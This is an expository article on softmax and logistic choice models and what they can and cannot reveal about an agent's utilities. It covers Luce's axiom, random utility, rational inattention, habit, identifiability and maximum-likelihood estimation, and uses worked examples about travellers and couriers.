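# Inferring an agent's goals from its choices: softmax and logistic models of utility and their limits

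## Utility, noisy choice and the softmax rule

A softmax choice model is a formula that relates how much an agent values each option to how often it picks that option. The agent picks better options more often than worse ones but sometimes picks a worse one, and the wider the gap in value, the more strongly it favors the better option. Researchers usually use the formula to infer values from choices. They record what a shopper, voter, laboratory subject or computer program chooses, find the values that best fit these choices, and interpret those values as utilities, numbers representing how much the agent wants each option. For two options the formula reduces to the logistic curve, so much of this work looks like ordinary logistic regression.

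The method builds on two older observations, that choices reveal preferences and that choices are noisy. It needs the noise because an agent that always made the same choice from the same options would reveal less about its goals than one whose choices sometimes varied.

### Revealed preference and utility

In consumer theory, the revealed preference approach infers preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026, *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*). A consumer who chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle she chose. The theorist then looks for a single preference ordering that would account for all her choices.

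A utility function represents such an ordering by assigning a number to every option, with the higher number going to whichever of two options the agent prefers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C.

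The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives an example that shows how little this theorem establishes. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The utilities 2, 1 and 0 represent her preferences, but so do 1000, 1 and 0, or any other descending triple. Such utilities are *ordinal*, meaning that only their order is meaningful.

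Now suppose she is perfectly consistent and always chooses Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam. An observer learns her ranking from the first few choices. Later choices add nothing, because she would choose Cardiff over Bangkok whether she liked it slightly more or far more.

A ranking is not enough for many purposes. For instance, averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. If one pair of prospects has ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. But raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four prospects and lifts the second average to 5, so the second pair now looks better.

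*Cardinal* utilities also measure the relative sizes of the gaps between options. The classic way to get them is to include lotteries among the options, a method Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. An experimenter can offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. The zero point and the unit are free, so the scale could equally run from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4.

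The traveller has still revealed only a ranking, now of lotteries. An observer can infer the distances between utilities from this ranking by assuming that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. An observer who doubts that assumption, or who cannot offer the agent lotteries, needs another source of information about those distances.

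Scholars also disagree about what a preference is. Some economists identify it with a disposition to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, because an agent that has to choose will always pick one of the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and this judgement explains the choice. On that view, utilities inferred from behaviour are a hypothesis about the agent's evaluations, which can be false even where it fits the behaviour well.

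### The same question, asked twice

Real agents, unlike the perfectly consistent traveller, sometimes change their choices when nothing obvious has changed. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with a few other questions in between. On average over 53 surveys, 23% of respondents changed their answer. People who answered by flipping a coin would change their answer half the time. This instability also seems to be long-standing. Jenke and King calculate that between 11% and 33% of people switched in a 1948 panel study that asked for their vote choice twice, a month apart. Bad question wording does not explain much of the instability, which did not fall detectably in four randomised comparisons when they rewrote questions from a national election survey to meet current standards.

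Choices between gambles are about as unstable. In an experiment that *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) analyses, subjects chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries on two occasions, and the average subject switched on slightly more than 29% of the pairs. The majority choice changed for only 4 of the 91 pairs, and in all four the two lotteries had similar expected values. Choice frequencies, at least across a group, are therefore much more stable than individual choices.

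People tend to choose less consistently when two options are closer in utility. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) found this by estimating each participant's utilities from 20 pairs of lotteries and then measuring how consistently the same person chose on 37 other pairs. Psychologists have known the same effect for over a century from simpler tasks, such as judging which of two lines is longer. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a work on learning a person's preferences from choices between stretches of behaviour, treats choice as random because someone who is nearly indifferent may well answer differently on another day.

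This gives an observer the missing information about gaps in utility. If the traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok 55% of the time and Bangkok over Amsterdam 95% of the time, the observer would naturally infer that Cardiff and Bangkok are close in utility and Amsterdam is far below both. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu built this inference into a definition of utility that doesn't require lotteries. On his definition, the agent is more likely to choose a over b than c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is larger than u(c) − u(d).

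Inferring a utility gap from how often people choose each option fails if their answers vary for reasons unrelated to the gap, and there is evidence that some people's do. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, repeated questions about lotteries three times. When other questions separated the repetitions, 90% of subjects changed at least one answer. When the repetitions came in a row, and subjects knew they would, 71% still did. Most of those who switched in a row said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge. Switching happened almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, but differences in expected utility predicted it poorly. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of their subjects wanted a mixture of the two lotteries. If so, a 60–40 split may be the mixture a person wanted, and an observer who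 converts it into a utility gap would misread it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the lottery pairs in that experiment had either very small or very large utility gaps, so a simple label of "hard" or "easy" absorbed the whole effect of the gap. When they added 30 intermediate pairs, the gap did predict inconsistency. They also let people openly choose a randomising device, and rejected the hypothesis that the mixtures people chose matched the proportions in their repeated choices. When a coin flip cost money, participants chose it 4.5% of the time. The reply seems to me to pose a serious problem for models of deliberate mixing when repetitions are scattered among other questions, which is how observers normally gather choice data. It does less to explain why people switch when the same question is asked three times in a row, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like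 to randomise.

### The softmax rule

Debreu's condition links more lopsided choices to larger gaps without fixing how much larger. The softmax rule supplies an exact conversion. Call the set of options that the agent faces in one decision the *menu*. The probability that the agent picks option A is

P(A) = exp(β × u(A)) / [sum of exp(β × u(X)) over every option X on the menu]

Here u is the agent's utility function and β ≥ 0 is the *precision*, which sets how sharply choices follow utility differences. It is also called inverse temperature, sensitivity or a rationality coefficient. Exponentials keep every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

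Take three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0. At precision 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the agent picks the best option with probability 7.389/11.107, or 0.665. The same arithmetic at other precisions gives:

| Precision β | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
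| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Infinite (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When precision is zero, the utilities have no effect and the agent chooses uniformly at random. In the limit of infinite precision, the agent always takes the best option, splitting its choices evenly if several tie for best. This is the case of the perfectly consistent traveller, whose choice frequencies give no information about the sizes of the utility gaps.

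*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows that raising precision makes an option more likely to be chosen as long as its utility is above the current average, with each utility weighted by its choice probability. A second-best option can therefore become more popular because the agent has become better at choosing. When the middle utility is 1.5 instead of 1, the middle option's probability rises from 0.333 at precision zero to 0.348 at precision 1, then falls to 0.265 at precision 2.

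To go from frequencies back to utilities, take the ratio of two choice probabilities and then its natural logarithm. This is the *log-odds*, and under the softmax rule it has a very simple form:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × (u(A) − u(B))

In the row for precision 1, the ratio of the two leading options' probabilities is 0.665/0.245, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is 1, which equals the gap between their utilities. In the row for precision 2, the log-odds is 2. An observer who knows the precision can divide the log-odds by it to recover the utility gap of 1.

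With only two options on the menu, the rule becomes the *logistic model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

At precision 1, a utility gap of 0 between two options gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.731, and a gap of 2 gives it 0.881. The curve flattens as the probability nears 1, so each further increase in the gap changes behaviour less.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the softmax rule from an axiom about choice probabilities, and the economist Daniel McFadden derived it from an agent that maximises utility plus a random term. Neither derivation establishes that agents choose by it rather than by another rule that makes higher-utility options more likely.

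Several fields use the rule under different names. Econometricians call it multinomial logit and use it to study, for example, consumer demand. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that it is routinely used in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, and in game theory, where it underlies quantal response equilibrium, a theory of players who favour better moves without always making the best one. In inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, it is usually called Boltzmann rationality. AI developers fit the two-option form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to people's comparisons of pairs of answers to produce a reward model, which scores new answers.

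### What choices can determine

A quantity is *identifiable* if the choice probabilities determine it uniquely, given unlimited data and a correct model. If the utilities are already known, the precision β is identifiable as long as at least one menu contains options with different utilities, because each value of β then produces different odds between those options.

A utility function is *partially identified* if the choice probabilities narrow it down only to a known set of possibilities. Suppose an experimenter offers the menus {a, b}, {c, d} and {c, d, e}. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that she can compare a with b, and can compare c, d and e with one another, but cannot learn whether the agent prefers a to c, however much data she collects from these menus. The utilities of two options are comparable only if a chain of overlapping menus connects them.

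Identifiability concerns what an observer could learn from unlimited data. A quantity is *precisely estimable* if an observer can recover it with useful accuracy from the data at hand. At precision 1, a utility gap of 5 makes the agent pick the worse of two options about 7 times in a thousand, and a gap of 6 about 2 or 3 times in a thousand. Unlimited data would distinguish the two gaps, but a hundred choices would hardly do so. Helzner found a less obvious case with simulated agents that chose among prospects of uncertain outcome. Adding choices among lotteries with known odds made the agents' utilities identifiable, but with the total number of choices held equal, it narrowed the range of uncertainty around those utilities by less than 1%.

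A model is *misspecified* if its assumptions do not match how the agent, or the group of agents, produced the choices. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, in *Discrete Choice & Applications*, describe travellers who split evenly between a bus and a bicycle. A second bus then takes half of the first bus's riders and none of the cyclists, leaving each bus with 25% of the travellers and the bicycle with 50%. Under the softmax rule, adding an option does not change the odds between existing ones, so the odds between the first bus and the bicycle should have stayed even. Fitting the rule to more data from these travellers would give more stable estimates of the utilities, but those utilities would still not describe the travellers.

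## Three derivations of the softmax rule and what each says utility is

The softmax rule failed in the bus and bicycle example because a new option changed the odds between two old ones. Duncan Luce's 1959 derivation assumes that this never happens, and it uses only choice probabilities. Two later derivations start from a process inside the agent. One assumes that the agent's tastes fluctuate, and the other assumes that deliberation takes effort. All three lead to the same formula, but the utilities in it mean something different in each.

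### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom relates a menu to any smaller menu inside it. Take a menu of coffee, tea and milk. The probability of choosing coffee from it has to equal the probability of choosing a hot drink from it, times the probability of choosing coffee when only the two hot drinks are on offer:

P(coffee from all three) = P(coffee or tea from all three) × P(coffee from {coffee, tea})

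If the agent chooses every option with positive probability, the axiom is equivalent to a condition on odds (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020, *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*). For example, the odds of choosing coffee over tea must be the same whether or not milk is available. Economists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The softmax rule follows in a few steps. Pick any option o as a benchmark and give it a weight of 1. Give every other option a the weight v(a) = P(a)/P(o), its odds against the benchmark. Constant odds guarantee that every menu containing both a and o yields the same weight. On a menu that contains a, b and o, dividing one weight by the other cancels P(o), so the odds of a against b are v(a)/v(b). Constant odds then carry this ratio over to every menu that contains a and b, including menus without the benchmark.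 Probabilities that are proportional to the weights and add up to one must have the form

P(a) = v(a) / [sum of v(x) over every option x on the menu]

If we write u(a) for the natural logarithm of v(a), this becomes the softmax rule at precision 1. Suppose a traveller chooses Cardiff over Amsterdam at odds of 6 to 1 and Bangkok over Amsterdam at 3 to 1. With Amsterdam as the benchmark, the weights are 6 for Cardiff, 3 for Bangkok and 1 for Amsterdam. She should therefore choose them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when all three are available, and Cardiff over Bangkok at 2 to 1. Her utilities are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Using a different benchmark would multiply all the weights by one constant, which adds the same amount to every utility.

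The argument needed a menu with three options. An observer who sees only choices between pairs cannot test Luce's axiom, because a pair contains no smaller menu with a choice in it. The odds for different pairs must still be consistent with each other. Since the traveller's odds are 2 to 1 for Cardiff over Bangkok and 3 to 1 for Bangkok over Amsterdam, they must be 6 to 1 for Cardiff over Amsterdam. The University of Chicago lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) list a similar requirement as a separate assumption, the irrelevance of the benchmark.

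Real datasets usually contain some pairs and some larger menus. For these, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove a test that covers every case. Find a loop of options in which each neighbouring pair appears together on some observed menu. Multiply the probabilities of choosing each option over the next one around the loop, then do the same in the opposite direction. The softmax rule can account for the data if and only if the two products are equal for every such loop. (If the agent never chooses some option from a menu, the test leaves that option out of that menu.)

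Suppose an experimenter offers only the menus {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. The choices can still refute the softmax rule, even though no three of the pairs form a loop and no menu lies inside another, which leaves no two menus on which to check Luce's axiom. If the agent chooses a over d more often than b over d, a must have a larger weight than b. If it also chooses b more often than a from {a, b, c}, b must have the larger weight, so no set of weights fits both results.

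Some designs contain no loops. One is the "star" design, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out is often used by experimental economists and psychologists. The experimenter pairs every option with the same reference option and collects no other choices. Any frequencies strictly between zero and one will then fit the softmax rule perfectly, because the observer can set each option's weight equal to its observed odds against the reference. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the rule, although the data determine the weights and predict choices from every other menu of the same options. Adding one pair that leaves out the reference option closes a loop and makes the rule testable.

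This derivation assumes nothing about what the agent wants. The same axiom could describe a listener who judges which of several tones is loudest, and each tone's weight would then measure how strongly it draws the response "loudest". Luce's premises establish only that u(a) is the logarithm of a response strength. Calling it a utility adds a claim about why the agent responds as it does.

### Random utility and Gumbel noise

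In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option produces an inner response that varies from occasion to occasion, and that the subject picks the option with the strongest response at that moment. Economists call this a *random utility model*. On each occasion option a has a total utility of u(a) + ε(a), where u(a) is fixed and ε(a) is random, and the agent always takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed that the random terms were normally distributed. McFadden's version, circulated in the working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), brought the softmax form into econometrics.

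The random terms produce the softmax rule if they are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, for which

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, a mean of about 0.577 and a variance of π²/6. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. Let Y be the random waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of one per minute. Then −log Y has exactly the Gumbel distribution. If u(a) = log v(a), the total utility of a is

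log v(a) − log Y(a) = log [v(a)/Y(a)]

The option with the highest total is therefore the one with the smallest Y(a)/v(a). Dividing the waiting time Y(a) by v(a) makes the event occur at a rate of v(a) per minute. The agent chooses as if each option had an alarm clock that rings at that option's rate, and it takes the option whose clock rings first.

The probability density for a's clock ringing first, at time y, is v(a) × exp(−v(a)y) multiplied, for each rival b, by the chance exp(−v(b)y) that b's clock has not yet rung. Integrating over y gives v(a) divided by the sum of the weights, which is Luce's formula. In the traveller's case, the three clocks together ring at a rate of 10 per minute, and Cardiff's clock accounts for 6 of those 10.

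Smaller noise means higher precision. If the total utility is u(a) + ε(a)/β, multiplying every total by β leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged and gives β × u(a) + ε(a), so the agent follows the softmax rule with precision β. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.28/β.

Gumbel noise is sufficient for Luce's axiom, and Yellott proved that it is also necessary under certain conditions. The random terms must be independent and share one distribution, and the probability of choosing one option over another must rise continuously and strictly with the utility gap. The observer must also know the choice probabilities for every menu that can be formed from a set of at least three options. A random utility model then permits exactly the same choice probabilities as Luce's axiom if and only if the noise is Gumbel.

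Each condition matters. If people choose only between pairs of options, the difference between two noise terms must follow a logistic curve, but some distributions other than the Gumbel also have logistic differences. The mathematician Laha constructed one in 1964. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. Yellott also conjectured that menus of up to three options would determine the type of distribution for any noise, but he later refuted this with two different distributions that no experiment on three options could tell apart. Three options are still enough to identify the Gumbel, because a mathematical property of that distribution rules out such a match.

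Without independence, the noise distribution cannot be recovered from choices. Adding the same random term to every option's total does not change which total is highest, so infinitely many noise distributions produce the same choices. Independence is also the condition that real choices violate most visibly. Under any model with independent, identically distributed noise, two options that tie against each other must do equally well against a third. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which people picked the larger of two rectangles. Two rectangles of equal area tied, but a slightly larger one beat the first 85% of the time and the second, whose shape was less similar to its own, only 67% of the time.

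Even where independence holds, a model can fall short of exact equivalence with the softmax rule and still give nearly the same choice probabilities. Suppose an analyst scales normal noise so that a utility gap of 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.731, as in the logistic model. At a gap of 2, the normal model gives 0.891 and the logistic model gives 0.881. An observer would need thousands of choices to distinguish these two probabilities reliably.

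Yellott also found a weaker premise that leads to the Gumbel distribution. If an agent chooses one drink from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, it seems reasonable that the total probability of coffee should not depend on k. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, this is guaranteed only if the noise is Gumbel. The largest of k draws from a Gumbel distribution also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log k, so every drink gains the same amount. Duplicating only the coffee would still raise its total probability, as in the bus problem.

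The random utility model gives u a psychological meaning that Luce's weights lack. Every Gumbel term has the same mean, so u(a) − u(b) is the average difference between the agent's fluctuating utilities for a and b. But Chierichetti and colleagues show that any random utility model is equivalent to a distribution over rankings of the options, because its choice probabilities depend only on how often each ranking occurs. An agent that ranks Cardiff above Bangkok on 73.1% of occasions but has no strength of preference chooses Cardiff as often as one with a utility gap of 1 and Gumbel noise, so the size of the gap comes from the assumption about the noise.

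### Costly deliberation

The softmax rule also describes an agent that solves an optimisation problem. This agent controls the probability p(a) with which it takes each option, and maximises

[sum of p(a) × u(a)] + (1/β) × H(p), where H(p) = −[sum of p(a) × log p(a)]

H is the *entropy* of the choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices across the options. It is zero if the agent always picks the same option and highest if it picks uniformly at random.

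Adding a small amount of probability to option a raises the objective by u(a) − [log p(a) + 1]/β per unit. At the best probabilities, this gain must be equal for all options, since otherwise the agent could do better by shifting probability towards an option with a larger gain. So u(a) − [log p(a)]/β is the same for every option, which makes p(a) proportional to exp(β × u(a)).

With utilities 2, 1 and 0 and a precision of 1, the softmax probabilities give an expected utility of 1.575 and an entropy of 0.832, which sum to 2.408. Always taking the best option gives a sum of 2, and choosing uniformly gives 2.099.

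Now suppose the agent has a *habit* q, a set of probabilities with which it would choose if it did not deliberate. Instead of rewarding entropy, the objective charges the agent for departing from the habit:

[sum of p(a) × u(a)] − (1/β) × [sum of p(a) × log (p(a)/q(a))]

The same step now makes u(a) − [log (p(a)/q(a))]/β constant, which gives

p(a) = q(a) × exp(β × u(a)) / [sum of q(x) × exp(β × u(x)) over every option x on the menu]

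A uniform habit cancels and leaves the ordinary softmax rule.

In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay offered an explanation for why departing from a habit should carry a penalty, and why the penalty should be this particular amount. In their theory of rational inattention, the agent does not know how much the options are worth, and it loses a fixed amount of utility for each unit of information it gathers, with information measured by entropy. An agent that gathers information optimally then chooses by the formula above, where 1/β is the utility lost per unit of information. The habit q(a) is how often the agent chooses a, averaged over all the situations it might be facing.

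For example, an agent chooses between two boxes, one empty and one holding a prize worth 1. It knows that the prize is in box A three times in four. At a precision of 2, the agent's best strategy is to open A 83% of the time overall. It opens A 97% of the time when the prize is in A, but opens B only 61% of the time when the prize is in B. An observer who applied the ordinary softmax rule with the correct precision would infer a utility gap of 1.79 in the first situation and 0.21 in the second, although the gap is 1 in both. At a precision of 1, information about the prize's location is not worth acquiring, so the agent opens A wherever the prize is.

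This habit depends partly on what the agent wants. The agent leans towards A because A is usually worth more. If the experimenter moved the prize to B more often, a well-adapted agent would change its habit.

One objection to the theory is that finding the optimal strategy seems harder than making the original choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues respond with a simple procedure that produces approximately the same probabilities. The agent keeps one option as its current favourite, compares it with another, keeps the winner and repeats until time runs out. In each comparison, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold for one of the options. If neither option starts closer to its threshold, the probability that the better one wins is exactly a logistic function of the difference in value, and the height of the threshold acts as the precision. An agent could therefore choose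 as if it had solved the optimisation problem without representing that problem.

### What the fitted number means

If a traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time, the log-odds in favour of Cardiff are about 1 under all three derivations. On Luce's account, this number measures how much stronger her tendency to choose Cardiff is. If her tastes fluctuate, she prefers Bangkok on 27% of occasions, and the number measures her average preference for Cardiff in units set by the size of the fluctuations. If her attention is limited, her Bangkok trips are mistakes, and she would always choose Cardiff after enough thought.

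An adviser who overrules her choices of Bangkok would help her in the last case but frustrate her if her tastes fluctuate. The choice frequencies are the same either way, and they also look the same in data pooled across many people who each make one choice. As He and Natenzon note, economists who study demand usually treat choice probabilities as the shares of a population with different tastes, while psychologists and experimental economists treat them as the variability of one person. If the probabilities are population shares, nobody needs to have a utility gap of 1 between the two cities.

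The noise in the random utility equation can be interpreted in more than one way. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the same equation with Gumbel noise, but in their model the noise consists of errors in evaluating the options under time pressure. In their example, a person chooses among four QR codes with 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares and earns one euro for each black square in the chosen code. With unlimited time she would always take the last, but if she can inspect only a few squares of each, she will sometimes take another. Even with ten minutes to count the squares, three research assistants returned three different sets of numbers. Taking a code with fewer black squares is clearly a mistake because it earns her less money, but no such external standard exists for choices between holidays or meals.

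Analysts often use the softmax rule without saying which derivation they assume. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observed that they can use the logit model, or misuse it, "without reference to choice theoretic foundations". This does little harm when they want to predict choices under unchanged conditions, but it matters more when they want to know what the agent is trying to get or how it would choose with more time.

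### Separating habit from utility

Habits create a more serious problem, because they can make an observer wrong about which option the agent prefers. With a habit q, the log-odds of a against b are

β × [u(a) − u(b)] + log [q(a)/q(b)]

Suppose the agent chooses *a* over *b* 88% of the time, so the log-odds are about 2. At a precision of 1, a utility gap of 2 with no habit would produce this. So would a gap of 0 with a habit of choosing *a* 88% of the time, or a gap of 1 in favour of *b* with a habit of choosing *a* 95% of the time.

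More data of the same kind would not separate utility from habit if the habit's odds between any two options are the same on every menu. The sum β × u(a) + log q(a) then behaves like an ordinary utility, so the choices satisfy Luce's axiom and pass every loop test, and the observer can recover only the sum.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate the rule's parts by varying how long the agent has to decide. They assume that utility and habit stay fixed while the precision depends on the deadline. When there is no time to deliberate, the precision is zero and the agent chooses by habit alone. With more time, the log-odds between two options differ from their values in these immediate choices by the precision times the utility gap.

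The following invented agent chooses between pairs drawn from three options:

| Time to decide | Chooses a over c | Chooses b over c | Chooses a over b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
| 2 seconds | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 6 seconds | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.378 |

Two seconds of deliberation raised the log-odds of a against c from 1.5 to 2.0 and the log-odds of b against c from 0 to 1.0. The increase for b was twice the increase for a, so if u(c) = 0 and u(b) = 1, then u(a) = 0.5. The agent prefers b but has a strong habit of choosing a, which 6 seconds of thought overcome and 2 seconds do not. An observer who saw only the choices made after 2 seconds would wrongly conclude that a is the best option.

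Comparing deadlines tests the assumption that utility and habit are fixed. By 6 seconds the log-odds of choosing a over c have risen by 2.0 and those of choosing b over c by 4.0, the same ratio as before. If the ratio changed with the deadline, no fixed utility and habit could fit the data. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a converse for options that vary continuously. If choices satisfy Luce's axiom at every deadline, and longer deadlines never reverse which of two shifts in log-odds is larger, then some fixed utility, fixed habit and time-dependent precision reproduce all the choices.

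The observer could vary something other than time, such as the agent's experience with the task, as long as it changes the precision and leaves utility and habit alone. The immediate choices are harder to replace. Without them, an observer who knows that precision rises with time could still work out from the rows for 2 and 6 seconds that b lies twice as far above c in utility as a does, but she could not recover the habit. Precisions of 1 and 4 fit those rows with the habit shown in the table, but precisions of 2 and 5 fit them equally well with a weaker habit of choosing a over c and a habit of choosing c over b.

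The deadline method also assumes that immediate choices do not depend on the agent's current evaluation, but these choices can still reflect its goals. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow that the habit may reflect earlier information. For example, a shopper may grab the same brand of coffee without looking because she compared the brands carefully years ago. The method would attribute that part of her preference to habit, and an observer who discarded the habit as noise would underestimate how much she likes the coffee.

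## Estimating utilities from choices by logistic regression

Most of the examples so far started from known choice probabilities, but an observer normally has only a finite table of choices. Each row lists a menu and the option the agent took from it. As in any logistic regression, the standard way to estimate utilities from such a table is *maximum likelihood*, which finds the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

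### The likelihood and its slope

If the agent makes each choice independently, the probability of the whole table is the product of the softmax probabilities of its rows. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over all rows of [u(chosen option) − log (sum of exp(u(x)) over every option x on the menu)]

The precision β does not appear because the choices determine only the product β × u, so the observer sets β to 1 and measures utility in the resulting unit.

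To find the maximum, consider what happens when u(a) rises slightly. The first term in the brackets rises by the same amount in every row where the agent chose a. The second term rises by P(a) times that amount in every row where a was on the menu. Bierlaire, in *Binary choice*, a set of lecture notes, works this out for two options, and larger menus give the same result:

slope for u(a) = (times the agent chose a) − (times the model expects it to choose a)

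At the maximum, every slope is zero, so the model's expected count for each option equals the actual count. If the agent chose a more often than the model predicts, the observer should raise u(a). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Elo ratings of chess players work this way. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls in proportion to the loser's probability of winning, as calculated from their ratings before the game.

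Observers often describe options by features, such as price and travel time, and assume that utility is a weighted sum of them. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a feature's weight is then the feature's total over the chosen options minus its expected total under the model.

Raising u(a) raises the expected count for a while the actual count stays fixed, so the slope falls as u(a) rises. The same holds for feature weights. When the weights change in any fixed direction, the curvature of the log-likelihood is minus the variance of the resulting utility changes across each menu, computed under the model's choice probabilities and summed over the rows. A variance cannot be negative, so the log-likelihood is *concave* and has no second peak on which an algorithm could get stuck. Bierlaire credits this result to McFadden and notes that it requires utility to be linear in the parameters.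 A neural network that computes utilities does not meet this requirement, so two training runs on the same choices can end at different fits.

### An example with three options

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73 times in 100, and B over C 73 times in 100, and an observer fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one score. The log-odds for each pair are log(73/27), or about 0.99. With C at 0, the best fit puts B at 0.99 and A at 1.99. The logistic function of 1.99 is 0.88, so the model predicts that the agent would choose A over C about 88 times in 100, although the agent has never faced that choice.

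With 100 choices per pair, the standard error of each gap is about 0.23, so a 95% interval for the gap between A and B runs from 0.55 to 1.44. The prediction for A against C combines the errors in both gaps, and its interval runs from 80 to 93 choices in 100.

Now suppose the observer also offers A against C, and the agent chooses A 80 times in 100. No three scores reproduce all three frequencies. The best fit shrinks both gaps to 0.82 and predicts 69, 69 and 84 choices of the better option. These predictions miss the observed count for every pair but match the total for each option. For example, the agent chose A 153 times, and the fitted model's expected total is 69.3 + 83.7 = 153. Whether the mismatch counts against the model depends on how much data there is. With these numbers, a discrepancy at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the model were correct.

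### Reading a classifier's weights

Many agents face one offer at a time and accept or refuse it. A logistic classifier can be trained to predict these decisions. It computes a weighted sum of the offer's features plus a constant (the *intercept*) and passes this score through the logistic function. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative of the log-likelihood above, so training the classifier also fits a choice model. In that model, the score is the utility of accepting minus the utility of refusing, multiplied by the precision.

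For example, suppose that a courier sees the pay in euros and the duration in minutes of each delivery, and that the fitted score is

score = 0.5 × pay − 0.1 × minutes − 2

An extra minute lowers the score by 0.1 and an extra 20 cents raises it by 0.1, so the courier trades time for money at 20 cents a minute, or 12 euros an hour. This rate is the ratio of the two weights. If the courier chose twice as precisely, all three numbers in the score would double and the rate would stay the same.

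The intercept is the negative of the value of refusing, measured relative to an imaginary delivery that pays nothing and takes no time. Here, refusing is worth 2 units, or 4 euros. The courier accepts half the time when the pay equals 4 euros plus 20 cents a minute, which is 10 euros for a 30-minute delivery. If that delivery pays 12 euros, the score is 1 and she accepts 73% of the time.

This reading assumes that no other influence on accepting is constant across offers. If the courier dislikes setting out, or has a habit of pressing "accept", the intercept absorbs that too. In pairwise comparisons, the intercept measures a bias towards whichever option comes first. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) includes such a term for the order in which evaluators see two language models' answers. The observer can separate this bias from the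 quality of the answers if the same item sometimes appears first and sometimes second.

Some features change the value of refusing as well as the value of accepting. Rain makes cycling unpleasant, but it may also make waiting on the street less pleasant. The weight on rain measures the difference between the two effects, so a weight of zero does not show that the courier is indifferent to rain.

### Accurate predictions with misleading weights

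Suppose the platform pays exactly 50 cents a minute for every delivery. Pay and duration now always move together, and the courier's score reduces to 0.15 × minutes − 2. All of the following weights produce it:

| Weight per euro | Weight per minute | Apparent attitude to time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Wants 20 cents for each minute |
| 0.3 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0 | 0.15 | Enjoys long deliveries and ignores pay |

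More data under the same tariff would not distinguish these couriers. If the platform halved its rate, a 40-minute delivery would pay 10 euros. At that rate, the courier in the first row would accept it 27% of the time and the one in the third row 98% of the time. A classifier that predicts well on new offers from the old tariff could have any of these weights.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *The Missing Coefficients* that pairwise choices carry no direct information about the weights in any direction in which the compared options never differ. Real features rarely have an exact linear relationship, but strong correlation between them still leaves their individual weights very uncertain.

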